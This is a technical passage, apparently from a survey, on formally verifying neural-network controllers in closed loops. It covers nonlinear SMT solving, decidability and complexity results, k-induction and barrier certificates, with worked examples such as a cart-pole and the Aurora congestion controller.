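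Gao, Kong and Clarke (2013), in *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs*, build this into a solver, dReal. A formula can refer to the solution of a differential equation without giving its closed form, and dReal computes numerical bounds that enclose the solution when needed. Formulas can also state that a condition holds throughout a step. This matters for plants that switch between modes, such as a thermostat, where the equations of one mode apply only while the state stays within certain limits.

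### Four ways to solve nonlinear constraints

If Next contains drag, products of variables or sines, the simplex method alone is not enough. Solvers use four main techniques, which differ in how reliable their answers are. Safety proofs depend on "unsat" answers, while a "sat" answer should provide a counterexample.

To see the differences, suppose one step of a plant is x′ = x(1 − x), with x between 0 and 1, and we want to check whether x′ can exceed 0.3. It can't, because its maximum is 0.25, at x = 0.5.

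**Cylindrical algebraic decomposition** (CAD), which George Collins introduced in 1975, divides space into finitely many cells so that no polynomial in the formula changes sign within a cell. Testing one point per cell is then enough. In the example, the polynomials are x, x − 1 and x² − x + 0.3. The last has no real roots, so the only cuts are at 0 and 1. This gives five cells: the two points, the interval between them, and the two outer parts of the line. None of the test points −1, 0, 1/2, 1 and 2 satisfies the formula, so it has no solution.

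Both answers are exact. A solution may be irrational, but a solver can store √2 as the root of x² − 2 between 1 and 2. In the worst case, the running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables. The function 2^(2ⁿ), for example, grows from 16 at n = 2 to about 10¹⁹ at n = 6. Even so, *Exploiting Strict Constraints in the Cylindrical Algebraic Covering* (2023) notes that every complete algorithm for polynomial constraints in an SMT solver builds on CAD. Newer variants avoid much of the work. The method in *Deciding the Consistency of Non-Linear Real Arithmetic Constraints* (Ábrahám, Davenport and colleagues, 2020) starts from a sample point that fails, expands it to a cell that fails for the same reason, and picks the next sample outside that cell. It stops when a sample satisfies the constraints or when the cells, which may overlap, cover the whole space. This is usually much faster,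 but its worst case is still doubly exponential, and it can't handle sines or exponentials.

**Incremental linearisation** refines only where necessary, as Marabou does for smooth activation functions. It replaces each nonlinear term with a new variable and adds linear facts about that variable. In the example, the solver replaces x² with s and starts with little more than s ≥ 0. The linear problem has the solution x = 0.5, s = 0, which gives x′ = 0.5. This solution is spurious because 0.5² is 0.25, not 0. The solver then adds the tangent to x² at x = 0.5 as a lower bound, s ≥ x − 0.25. Now x′ = x − s is at most 0.25, and the solver returns "unsat" after one correction.

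Cimatti and colleagues extend this method to the exponential function and the sine. The exponential curve bends upwards, so tangents bound it from below and lines between two of its points bound it from above. The coefficients of these lines would be irrational, so the solver takes them from Taylor polynomials that lie below the curve for the lower bounds and above it for the upper bounds. The sine bends downwards between 0 and π and upwards between π and 2π, so the solver also has to bound π, which it places between 333/106 and 355/113.

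An "unsat" answer is reliable because every added fact is true of the real function. A "sat" answer is harder to confirm, because a solver that uses rational numbers can't represent e^0.1 exactly. Cimatti and colleagues enclose the value in a small interval and check whether the formula is true for every number in it. If it is, a solution exists. On 887 bounded model checking problems, this check raised the number of confirmed "sat" answers from 44 to 72. The check can fail even when a solution exists, and, as in Marabou, the corrections may never end.

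**Interval propagation** gives each variable an interval and uses the constraints to narrow it. Suppose x(1 − x) > 0.3. Since 1 − x is at most 1, x must be above 0.3 and, by symmetry, below 0.7. So 1 − x is below 0.7, which forces x above 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43 and, by symmetry, below 0.57. One more round puts x above 0.525 and below 0.475, which is impossible. When narrowing stops making progress, the solver splits an interval in two and continues with each half. The method handles sines and exponentials as easily as products.

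"Unsat" is reliable as long as the solver rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. A positive answer is much weaker. If the threshold is 0.2501 instead of 0.3, the intervals close in on 0.5 more and more slowly. The solver eventually stops and returns a small box around 0.5 that might contain a solution, although in this case it doesn't. The solver iSAT3 reports such a box as a "candidate solution". When Cimatti and colleagues ran iSAT3 on 681 mathematical problems with no solution, it returned 137 candidates.

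**Delta-decisions** give this weaker answer an exact meaning. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) defines the δ-weakening of a formula by relaxing every constraint by a small number δ, so that f = 0 becomes |f| ≤ δ. A δ-complete solver returns either "unsat", which means that the original formula has no solution, or "δ-sat", which means that the weakened formula has one. If both are true, it may return either. With δ = 0.001 and a threshold of 0.2501, the weakened threshold is 0.2491, which the value at x = 0.5 exceeds, so the solver may return "δ-sat". With a threshold of 0.3, it must return "unsat". This relaxation makes the problem decidable for sines, exponentials and many differential equations, if every variable has a bounded range. Without the relaxation, adding the sine alone makes the problem undecidable.

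dReal implements the idea with interval propagation, and according to *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) it can produce proofs that certify its answers. For a proposed invariant, "unsat" proves the condition. "δ-sat" means that the condition fails or would fail after a perturbation of at most δ. Gao and colleagues argue that this is useful even when the condition holds, since a system that such a small disturbance would make unsafe is hardly safe in practice. That is reasonable for a car, but it can be too strict for a mathematical model. The one-variable loop from the beginning has the invariant 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, and at x = 0 the next state is exactly 0. The weakened question, whether x′ can be less than δ, has the solution x = 0 for every δ, however small. A δ-complete solver is therefore never obliged to confirm this invariant.

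"δ-sat" does not mean "probably sat". Gallego-Hernández, Lipparini and Mansutti (2026), in *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics*, compared solvers on 2,512 problems with sines and exponentials. With δ = 0.001, dReal returned "δ-sat" 558 times, and in 226 of these cases their own solver, Yices-TRA, proved there was no solution. Reducing δ to a billionth made little difference to dReal's results.

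Yices-TRA combines two of the techniques. It encloses the sine and the exponential between polynomials or ratios of polynomials, then passes the resulting problem to a procedure based on CAD. It proved 954 problems unsatisfiable, 44 more than MathSAT, a solver that uses incremental linearisation, and 311 more than dReal. Its lead over MathSAT was much larger at short time limits. Gallego-Hernández and colleagues take this as a hint that curved bounds converge faster while straight ones may scale better. Yices-TRA still gave no answer for about half of the problems within the limit of 1,000 seconds each.

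### The cart-pole in iSAT3

*Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues, 2015) was an early attempt to put a whole neural control loop into such a solver. It studied a cart that must balance a pole while moving along a rail. The network received the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, and it output a force every 20 milliseconds. Its neurons were sigmoids, and the equations of motion contained sines, cosines and divisions. The researchers chose iSAT3 because it was one of the few solvers that accepted all of these operations.

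The plant model comes from the C++ simulator used to train the network. It divides each period into ten Runge–Kutta steps of 2 milliseconds and includes no error term, so any proof would have applied only to the simulator. The printed algorithm shows how such a model can differ from the physical system. The weights of the averaged rates in a Runge–Kutta step must add up to 1, but the printed weights add up to 7/6. A cart moving at a steady 1 metre per second would therefore advance 23.3 millimetres per period instead of 20. It is unclear whether the program had the same error, but a solver would have accepted the formula either way.

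With the ten substeps written out, one period of the loop needed more than 400 constraints. iSAT3 breaks each constraint into elementary operations with auxiliary variables, and after narrowing one interval it has to revisit many others, often repeatedly and in an unfavourable order. For a simple property about which states are reachable from a given range, iSAT3 took 2 seconds for one period, 95 for two and 660 for three, and it exceeded the 900-second limit for four. For a harder property, which required reasoning backwards from a set of states, it could handle at most two periods.

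Scheibler and colleagues then added five functions to the solver itself, one that evaluated the entire network and four that each computed one component of the next state, so the solver no longer handled the intermediate results. Checking three periods now took 0.4 seconds and used 361 internal variables instead of 187,804. The simple property could now be checked for 500 periods, or 10 seconds of balancing, in 75 seconds. For the harder property, the longest run they report is 10 periods.

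The long runs needed higher-precision numbers. Every interval operation rounds outwards, and the dynamics can magnify the resulting error at each step. If the error doubles every period, each period loses one bit of accuracy, and the 53 bits of an ordinary floating-point number are used up within 53 periods. The run with 100 periods used 128-bit numbers, and the run with 500 used 1,024 bits. More bits reduce only the rounding error. The intervals still widen because the method ignores how the variables depend on each other, and the longest run still covers only the first 500 periods.

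## Which of these safety questions can be decided at all

A faster solver could check longer cart-pole runs, but not an unlimited number of periods. Whether a general method for proving unbounded safety can exist is a question for the theory of computation.

A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly for every input and always stops. How long the algorithm takes is a separate matter. For a closed loop there are three questions:

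- **One step:** does some state in a given set have a successor in another given set?
- **N steps:** can a run from Init leave Safe within N steps?
- **All steps:** can a run from Init ever leave Safe?

The main condition of an inductive invariant, that no step leads out of it, is a one-step question.

Two complexity classes, NP and PSPACE, describe how hard the decidable cases are. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer, which here means that a violation exists, has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP reduces to it. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP. Most researchers expect PSPACE to be larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

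The following results hold for ReLU networks with linear or piecewise linear plants. They assume that N and the bit widths are written in unary, so a bound of 50 steps counts as 50 symbols rather than two.

| Question | Loop over the reals | Fixed-width loop |
|---|---|---|
| One step | decidable, NP-complete | decidable, NP-complete |
| N steps | decidable, NP-complete | decidable, NP-complete |
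| All steps | undecidable from two state variables on | decidable, PSPACE-complete |

### A fixed number of steps over the reals

For each on/off pattern of the neurons, one step of the loop is a list of linear inequalities, which linear programming can solve in polynomial time. Trying all the patterns therefore decides the question.

The pattern also serves as the certificate that puts the problem in NP. The Reluplex paper of 2017 proposed the violating input as the certificate. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out a gap in this argument: an input is a list of real numbers, and nothing in the proof limits how many digits they need. Their repaired proof uses the pattern as the certificate instead. A standard theorem about linear programs then guarantees that if any violating input exists, one exists with polynomially many digits.

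Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three different values. But if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Ten ReLUs, for instance, give at most 1,024 linear programs, however many inputs the network has. NP-completeness alone doesn't imply that the worst case takes exponential time, or that the problem is hard for a typical controller.

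Checking N steps is no different in principle from checking one, because N copies of the network and the plant chained together form one larger piecewise linear system. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) proves decidability for a wide class of such systems, which may include several controllers, controllers with memory, and disturbances. The properties can be any combination of linear conditions at particular steps.

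*On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* (Bazille, Bournez and colleagues, 2016) shows that the N-step question for continuous piecewise linear maps is NP-complete with two or more state variables. It is in NP because the numbers stay short when written in binary. For example, N doublings produce the coefficient 2ᴺ, which has only N + 1 bits.

To prove hardness, Bazille and colleagues encode the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a list of whole numbers add up to a given target. For example, the list might be 3, 5 and 8 and the target 11. One state variable holds the position in the list and the sum so far, and the other holds a string of digits that determine which numbers to take. Each step reads one digit and either adds the next number or skips it. A run reaches the region "sum = 11" if and only if some selection works, and here 3 + 8 does. Init is a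 whole region, and most of its points don't encode any selection. The difficult part of the proof is making sure that none of those points reaches the target by accident.

The result depends on writing N in unary. In decimal, a bound of one million steps takes only seven digits to write, but the unrolled system still contains a million copies of the loop. Bazille and colleagues leave the complexity of the decimal version open.

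### A Turing machine made of ReLUs

Whether a controller is safe at every step is undecidable over the reals. If the plant is x′ = u, the network's output becomes the next state, and the closed loop is x′ = f(x), where f is the function the network computes. This f can be any continuous piecewise linear map, because a ReLU network can represent all of them. *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems* (Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon, 1994) shows that repeating a map of this kind can carry out any computation, even with only two variables.

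The standard model of computation is the Turing machine. It has a tape of cells that each hold one symbol, a head positioned over one cell, and a finite number of internal states. At each step the machine reads the symbol under the head, and a finite list of rules determines which symbol it writes, which state it enters and whether the head moves left or right. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every machine and every starting tape, whether the machine ever halts.

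Two real numbers can store the entire configuration of such a machine. In a decimal version of an encoding that Bazille and colleagues use, each symbol and internal state gets an even digit, with 0 for a blank cell.

- The digits of a are the symbols to the left of the head, nearest first.
- The digits of b are the internal state, the symbol under the head, and then the symbols to the right.

With a = 0.202 and b = 0.40202, for example, the machine is in state 4, the head is over a blank, and the symbols to its right are 2, 0 and 2. Suppose the rule for this case is to write 2, move right and enter state 6. The new values should then be a = 0.2202 and b = 0.6202, and two linear formulas produce them:

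- a′ = a/10 + 0.2
- b′ = 10·(b − 0.40) + 0.6

A move to the left works the same way, with a multiplied by 10 and b divided by 10.

The leading digits of a and b alone determine which formula applies, so each rule has its own rectangles in the plane. The rule above covers b from 0.40 to 0.41, and the next rectangle starts at 0.42 because all digits are even. A ReLU network's output is continuous, and the gap between rectangles lets the map change gradually from one formula to the other. No run that starts from a valid code ever enters a gap.

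Let 8 be the digit of the halting state, and let Safe be b ≤ 0.7. While the machine runs, b stays below 0.69, and when it halts, b is at least 0.8. If Init contains only the point that encodes the starting tape, the loop is safe for all time exactly when the machine never halts. An algorithm that decides unbounded safety would therefore decide the halting problem, so none exists. Limiting the size of the network doesn't help, because a universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape. The problem is therefore undecidable even for a single fixed network where only the initial state varies.

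Hosseini and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for neural controllers. They use a controller with memory and a plant that copies the controller's output, and rely on an earlier result that recurrent networks can simulate Turing machines. An older proof covers controllers without memory, but they point out an error in it in a footnote to the full version of *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*. To read the nearest symbol on the tape, the older proof uses a function, supposedly built from ReLUs, that rounds down to a whole number. No ReLU network can do this everywhere, because ReLU networks are continuous and rounding down jumps at every whole number.

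The gaps between codes repair the argument. In the older proof the symbols are the digits 0, 1 and 2, so ten times a code, z, always lies between 0 and 0.23, between 1 and 1.23, or between 2 and 2.23. The function

2·ReLU(z − 0.5) − 2·ReLU(z − 1)

is 0 on the lowest range and 1 on the two others. Adding a copy shifted by 1 gives the correct digit on all three, and its value in the gaps doesn't matter.

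These theorems don't cover the one-variable loop from the beginning. According to Koiran and colleagues, maps in one variable must be more complicated to have the same computing power, and in 2016 Bazille and colleagues still listed the decidability of the one-variable case as open.

Allowing nonlinear plants can't make the all-steps question easier, since the piecewise linear loops are a special case. Tarski's algorithm still decides safety for any fixed number of steps with polynomials, but nobody knows whether even the one-step question is decidable with exponentials.

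### Some safe loops have no invariant that a solver could check

If a loop is unsafe, checking N = 1, 2, 3 and so on eventually finds a violation, because each check is decidable. But safety for all time is undecidable, so no method can both detect every unsafe loop and confirm every safe one.

Because unbounded safety is undecidable, some safe loops have no inductive invariant that can be written in linear real arithmetic. If every safe loop had one, an algorithm could list all such formulas and check each against the three conditions, while also searching for longer and longer violations. One of the two searches would always succeed, which would make unbounded safety decidable. The same argument applies to polynomial formulas, because Tarski's algorithm can check those too. Any method that looks for an invariant in linear or polynomial arithmetic will therefore fail on some safe loops.

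### Rounding makes the question decidable

A fixed-width loop with m bits of state has 2ᵐ states. A shortest run to an unsafe state never visits the same state twice, so any reachable unsafe state can be reached within 2ᵐ − 1 steps. Unbounded safety is therefore decidable, but only in principle. If the four state variables of the cart-pole had 16 bits each, there would be about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ states, and visiting them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

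Memory is less of a problem than time. A procedure can confirm a violation by guessing a run one state at a time, storing only the current state and a step counter, which together take about 2m bits. Savitch's theorem shows that any such procedure can be replaced by an algorithm that doesn't guess and needs at most roughly the square of that memory, so the problem is in PSPACE.

Bazille and colleagues prove that it is also PSPACE-hard, for piecewise linear maps of two variables that round every new state down to a multiple of 2⁻ⁿ. The proof reuses the Turing machine encoding, but the tape is now finite because rounding keeps only a limited number of digits. As long as the machine stays within the tape, every code is already a multiple of 2⁻ⁿ, so rounding doesn't change it.

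The same result holds for a quantised network, which also rounds its internal computations. The memory argument only requires that the next state can be computed. For the hardness proof, each state variable can hold a single bit. The network can then compute "p and q" as ReLU(p + q − 1) and "not p" as 1 − p without any rounding, and these operations are enough to simulate a machine with a finite tape.

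### Does quantisation make a single step harder?

*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) proves that even the one-step question is PSPACE-hard for quantised networks. Because the corresponding problem for real-valued ReLU networks is NP-complete, the paper concludes that quantised networks are harder to verify. The theorem is correct, but it relies on two assumptions that rarely hold for a controller.

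The proof starts from logical formulas with "for all" and "there exists". Deciding whether such formulas are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. A simple example is "for every bit p there is a bit q that differs from p". The reduction puts all cases of p side by side in one word, so the network outputs the constant word 01 for p. It also outputs a second word for q, which depends on the network's input. The specification compares the two words bit by bit. Some input makes the second word 10, which differs from 01 in both places, so the formula is true.

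With k "for all" variables, there are 2ᵏ cases, and each word needs 2ᵏ bits. The reduction still counts as efficient because it writes word widths in binary, and 2ᵏ has only k + 1 binary digits. But with k = 30, a single neuron would hold about a billion bits, while real quantised networks typically use 8 or fewer per value.

The other assumption is that the specification applies logical operations to whole words. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the usual properties don't need such operations. Safety limits on a control value, for instance, are linear inequalities.

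Without these assumptions, the gap disappears. If the widths are written in unary, a violating input is short and easy to check, so the problem is in NP. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) goes further and shows that the problem stays in NP for linear specifications. For bit-vector specifications, it proves the missing upper bound, which makes the problem PSPACE-complete for fixed-point networks. Quantised networks may still be harder for today's solvers, but complexity theory doesn't explain why.

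### What undecidability leaves open

No tool can always finish and correctly decide safety for every piecewise linear loop. A particular loop may still be easy to decide. The one-variable loop needed only the invariant 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, and Hosseini and colleagues found invariants for some of their cart-pole controllers despite their own undecidability theorem.

Controllers often bring the state closer to a target point at every step, which makes safety easier to prove. Suppose each step reduces the distance to the target by at least 10%, all initial states are within distance 10, and every state within distance 1 is safe. After 22 steps, every run is within distance 1, because 10 × 0.9²² is about 0.98, and it stays there because the distance never grows. Checking the first 22 steps is therefore enough to prove safety for all time. The simulated Turing machine lacks this property, because every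 move of the head multiplies one of the two numbers by 10 and magnifies small differences.

It also depends on perfect precision. A disturbance that could shift a and b by up to a millionth at every step could corrupt the sixth digit after the decimal point and all later digits, which would break the simulation. This doesn't prove that loops with disturbances are decidable. Bazille and colleagues consider maps in which every step may deviate slightly from the exact value, and they do not know the complexity of that problem.

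## Unrolling the loop and k-induction over the reals

Checking a loop for a fixed number of steps n takes a single formula. It has one copy of the state for each sampling instant, and Next links each copy to the one after it:

Init(x₀) ∧ Next(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ Next(xₙ₋₁, xₙ) ∧ (¬Safe(x₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬Safe(xₙ))

A solution is a run from an initial state to an unsafe one, and "unsatisfiable" means that no run fails within n steps. This is bounded model checking, which the long cart-pole runs in iSAT3 used. Much current work checks safety only over a bounded horizon. For example, Akinwande and colleagues include the time horizon in their definition of a neural feedback system.

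k-induction can turn such a bounded check into a proof for all time by adding a query that doesn't mention Init at all.

### Base case and step case

The base case is bounded model checking for k − 1 steps. The step case requires that k safe states in a row never lead to an unsafe one, so the following formula must have no solution:

Safe(x₀) ∧ Next(x₀, x₁) ∧ Safe(x₁) ∧ … ∧ Safe(xₖ₋₁) ∧ Next(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬Safe(xₖ)

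If both the base case and the step case hold, the loop is safe. If it were not, some run from Init would have a first unsafe state. The base case guarantees at least k safe states before it, and the step case then rules it out. With k = 1, the step case is the ordinary check that no step leads out of Safe.

Larger values of k can help. Suppose the safe states of the one-variable loop were 0 ≤ x ≤ 3/2. With k = 1 the proof fails, because 1.2 is safe but its successor, −0.2, is not. With k = 2 the solver must also find a predecessor for a safe state whose successor is unsafe. Only safe states above 1 have unsafe successors, and no state has a successor above 2/3, so no such predecessor exists and the proof succeeds.

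This proof contains an ordinary invariant. If a loop has no disturbances and the step case holds, the states that are safe and stay safe for the next k − 1 steps form an inductive invariant. Here those are the states from 0 to 1, the same interval as before. So anything k-induction proves could also be proved with a suitable invariant, but with k-induction nobody has to write the invariant down.

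A larger k makes the query larger. The base case contains k − 1 copies of the network and the plant, and the step case contains k. With k = 10, the step case for the 100-neuron cruise control network has 1,000 neurons and up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ on/off patterns. The step case also tends to be harder because it starts from every safe state instead of a small initial set, and the wider range of inputs leaves more neurons that could be either on or off.

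*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* illustrates how verification time grows with the number of steps. It checks the tilt of a simulated lunar lander after a given number of steps. For the tightest limit on the tilt, an older tool that unrolls the network took 23 seconds for one step and 8,649 for five, and timed out at six. A more compact encoding took 6 seconds for one step and 1,392 for ten. Computing bounds first, to fix neurons as on or off, reduced the ten-step time to 396 seconds.

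### States that must differ

k-induction can also fail on a safe system. Suppose a system has a safe state A that no run from Init reaches, and a disturbance can either keep the system at A or push it to an unsafe state B. Then A, A, …, A, B satisfies the step formula for every k.

The standard remedy is to require that all the states in the step formula differ from each other. This is sound because a shortest run to an unsafe state never visits a state twice. It also makes k-induction complete for finite systems. The step formula contains k + 1 states, and if the system has only M states, they cannot all differ once k reaches M. The step case then holds automatically, and the base case has by then examined every run that matters. (In a loop without disturbances the rule adds nothing. If a state repeats, the run goes round in a circle and can't leave Safe later.)

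Over the reals, no such limit exists, because a run can visit new states forever. The one-variable loop with its original limits, −1/2 ≤ x ≤ 1, is an example. For any k, take the k states

−(1/2)·2^−(k−1), …, −1/4, −1/2

The loop doubles negative numbers, so a run that starts at −1/2^k reaches −1 after k steps. The k states before −1 are all different and lie in Safe, but −1 does not. For k = 3, the run is −1/8, −1/4, −1/2, −1. The step formula therefore has a solution for every k, even with the rule that the states must differ, and k-induction never proves this loop safe.

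Unbounded safety is undecidable, so every method fails on some loops, but k-induction fails even on this one, which has one neuron and a two-line safety proof. It fails because each step doubles negative states, so runs that start just below 0 can take arbitrarily long to leave the safe set, and no fixed number of safe steps rules them out. If each step instead subtracted 0.1 from negative states, no run could contain more than five negative safe states in a row, and k = 6 would be enough. On a fixed-width grid, the counterexample exists only up to some k, because halving the starting state to get a longer run must stop at the smallest unit.

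Strengthening the rule to require that the states differ by at least some fixed amount, such as 0.01, would make it unsound. The step case would eventually hold, because only finitely many such states fit into a bounded safe set. But if Init contained −2⁻⁵¹, the loop would be unsafe, and the run that leaves Safe would begin with dozens of states much closer together than 0.01.

Adding the lemma x ≥ 0 to the property strengthens the claim to 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, and k-induction then succeeds with k = 1. The lemma is not inductive by itself, since 1.2 satisfies it but its successor, −0.2, does not. Neither the lemma nor the upper limit from Safe can be proved by k-induction without the other.

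### k-induction on trained controllers

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) applies k-induction to trained controllers with the tool whiRL 2.0. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, whiRL 2.0 runs bounded model checking and then the step case, until it finds a violation or a proof or runs out of time. Marabou solves each query.

The main example is Aurora, a network that decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. It has 30 inputs, three measurements for each of the last ten decisions, and one hidden layer of 48 ReLUs. The plant is the internet, and there are no equations for it. Next essentially requires only that the history of measurements shift by one entry at each step.

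The two properties that Amir and colleagues proved for Aurora are liveness properties, which say that something good must eventually happen. In the step case, the solver searches for k bad states in a row, starting from any state. If none exist, every run reaches a good state within k steps. With k = 2 (96 ReLUs), the tool proved in a few seconds that Aurora eventually raises its sending rate if network conditions stay excellent. The proof that it eventually lowers the rate in poor conditions needed k = 5 (240 ReLUs) and took about 4.5 hours. The properties differ, so k may not explain the whole difference in time.

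They also proved a safety property of Pensieve, a network that chooses the resolution of streamed video. The property is that when downloads are slow, Pensieve lowers the resolution before the download ends. The proof took about 20 minutes and needed only k = 1, but it assumes that each four-second piece of video takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download.

Because each copy of the network adds so much work for the solver, training a smaller network can help. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) used k-induction to show that a spacecraft eventually reaches its docking region. To make this feasible, they cut the controller's two hidden layers from 256 neurons each to 20, replaced tanh with ReLU, and reduced the maximum starting distance from 150 metres to 5. For the craft's speed limit, which is a safety property, they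 instead used certificates, a method described below.

whiRL 2.0 can search for lemmas too, though only with help. The user chooses the relevant inputs and the output to bound, and the tool finds the bound by binary search, with one Marabou query per attempt. In excellent conditions Aurora should never reduce its sending rate, but earlier work had shown that it sometimes does. Within a few seconds the search produced a limit on how large that reduction can be. When Amir and colleagues trained several versions of Aurora to about the same reward, the bounds followed different patterns, so a lemma for one version need not hold for the next.

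Binary search relies on a single threshold, with counterexamples on one side and none on the other. The missing lemma for the one-variable loop has no such threshold. The interval from c to 1 is inductive only when c = 0. If c is negative, the state c doubles and leaves the interval, and if c is positive, the state 1 moves to 0, which is outside the interval.

### Invariants for controllers with memory

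Hosseini and colleagues study recurrent networks, which carry an internal memory from one step to the next. This memory is part of the state, so an invariant has to restrict it too. Their method looks for two invariants at the same time by applying the loop to whole sets of states.

The search for the minimal invariant starts from the initial states and computes their successors, then the successors of those, and so on. If a step adds no new states, the union of the sets computed so far is exactly the set of reachable states, which is the smallest invariant. For the one-variable loop, the search finishes after two steps with the interval from 0 to 2/3.

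The **maximal invariant** search starts from all states, safe or not. If every run is in Safe after a certain number of steps, wherever it began, only the first few steps from Init remain to be checked. This never happens in the one-variable loop, because negative states keep doubling. Anything this search proves within k steps can also be proved by k-induction with the same k, because k-induction has fewer runs to rule out.

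Hosseini and colleagues tried this on a cart that balances a pole. The cart had to stay within 1 unit of the centre forever, and the pole's angle had to stay below a limit ε, for which they used four values. They trained three networks:

| Recurrent layers | ε = π/40 | ε = π/30 | ε = π/20 | ε = π/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one of 16 neurons | violated | violated | violated | violated |
| one of 32 neurons | proved, 41 s | no result at depth 9 | no invariant, 7,571 s | no result at depth 9 |
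| two of 16 neurons | proved, 10 s | proved, 5 s | proved, 9 s | proved, 12 s |

The search depth was limited to nine steps and the time to 10,000 seconds. The violations took two or three seconds each to find.

The second row is odd because the proof in the first column also proves the other three bounds, with no further computation. A pole whose angle never exceeds π/40 also never exceeds π/30, π/20 or π/10.

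The third row has a larger problem. Three of its four proofs are maximal invariants at depth 1, where the algorithm as printed accepts only if every state is safe. The text suggests a slightly different test, that a single step takes every state to a safe one. Neither condition can hold for the ranges in the paper, where the cart's position runs from −4.8 to 4.8. A cart standing still at 4.8 doesn't get to within 1 unit of the centre in one control step. Perhaps the program began with a smaller set of states. The printed specification also limits the angle on only one side, so a pole that fell the other way would not count as a violation.

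The proofs also don't carry over to the original cart-pole equations, which contain sines and cosines that Hosseini and colleagues replace with piecewise linear approximations. They note that such approximations can be as precise as one likes, but they give no error bound and add no disturbance to cover the error. An approximation of this kind doesn't enclose the true curve. On the interval from 0 to 0.4, for instance, the straight line between the endpoints of the sine curve is up to 0.0041 too low. Without an enclosure like the strips around the sigmoid, the proofs hold only for the piecewise linear system and don't establish that the cart-pole itself is safe. The results are still useful evidence that a solver can find invariants for small recurrent controllers.

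### Certificates that may rise for a while

Control engineers often describe an invariant by a function B, called a barrier certificate. B is at most 0 on the initial states and positive on the unsafe ones, and no step increases it, so the states with B(x) ≤ 0 form an inductive invariant. They usually fix a template for B, such as polynomials of degree 3, and have a program search for the coefficients. If the search fails, they try a larger template.

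Simple templates can give very weak safety bounds. Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2025), in *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, give an example with random noise, where a certificate yields a lower bound on the probability of staying safe forever. The state starts between 2 and 2.3, each step halves it and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the unsafe states lie between 1.6 and 1.9. The first step almost certainly jumps over the unsafe states, since even from 2.3 the noise would have to be nine standard deviations to reach 1.6. The true probability of safety is practically 1, but the best polynomial certificate of degree 3 guarantees only 0.006, degree 6 guarantees 0.108, and degree 10 guarantees 0.389.

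k-induction loosens the conditions so that a simpler function may suffice. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, use a version with a small allowance ε:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state.
- B(x) > (k − 1)ε for every unsafe state.
- One step raises B by at most ε, from any state with B(x) ≤ (k − 1)ε.
- k steps together do not raise B, from any state with B(x) ≤ 0.

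A run starts at or below 0 and is back there after every k steps. In between it can rise at most k − 1 times, by ε each time, which is not enough to reach an unsafe state.

The fourth condition contains k copies of the loop, so the solver's work grows with k again, as it does with unrolling. The looser conditions also don't make more systems provable. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) restates a standard theorem that a safe system has a k-inductive certificate for every k, including k = 1, though the one-step certificate may be too complicated for the template.

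Wooding and colleagues train a small neural network to serve as B. They use Z3 or dReal to search for states that violate the conditions, and add these states to the training data. They found certificates with k = 2 or 3 for three systems, each with two state variables. In one of them, where k = 3 and ε = 0.1, the step from (0, 1.992) raises B from about 0.02 to 0.07, whereas an ordinary certificate does not allow B to rise at any step.

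In all three cases the same function failed the one-step conditions. Wooding and colleagues conclude that only the k-inductive conditions could have produced a valid solution for their hardest example, but the test doesn't support this. They trained the network to satisfy the looser k-inductive conditions, and another network of the same size might have satisfied the one-step conditions. Their remark that k-inductive training generally needed fewer rounds is more persuasive, although they give no figures for it.

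The dynamics in this work are only partly unknown. The method starts from a list of terms, such as x₁, x₂ and sin²(x₁), that must include every term in the true equations. It then computes the coefficients from one short, noise-free run. With six terms, seven steps are enough to determine the equations exactly. A missing term would invalidate the proof, and noisy data would require extending the method. None of the three systems has a neural controller, and the only network is the certificate.

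A large k helps most in monotone systems, where raising any state variable or input never lowers any part of the next state. The run from the top corner of a box never falls below any other run that starts in the box under the same inputs. One simulated run can therefore replace the k copies in the solver.

Alavi and colleagues demonstrate this on a road with two segments, where a density above 40 in either segment is unsafe. They divide the state space into only four boxes. With k = 1 the proof fails, because one step from the corner (40, 40) leads to about (41.7, 37.5). The jam eventually drains, and after 100 steps even this run is well below 40 in both segments. With k = 100, the method found a certificate in 0.05 seconds using the same four boxes. For a road with 1,000 segments they used k = 50,000, which took about nine minutes, but no solver could handle 50,000 copies of a neural network.

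Trained controllers are rarely monotone. Even the one-variable loop is not, since raising x from 1/3 to 1 lowers the next state from 2/3 to 0. Alavi and colleagues train their neural controllers to be monotone by construction. They also note that any system can be embedded in a monotone system with more variables, but they do not test this on an existing neural controller.

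## Building an invariant with IC3/PDR over the reals

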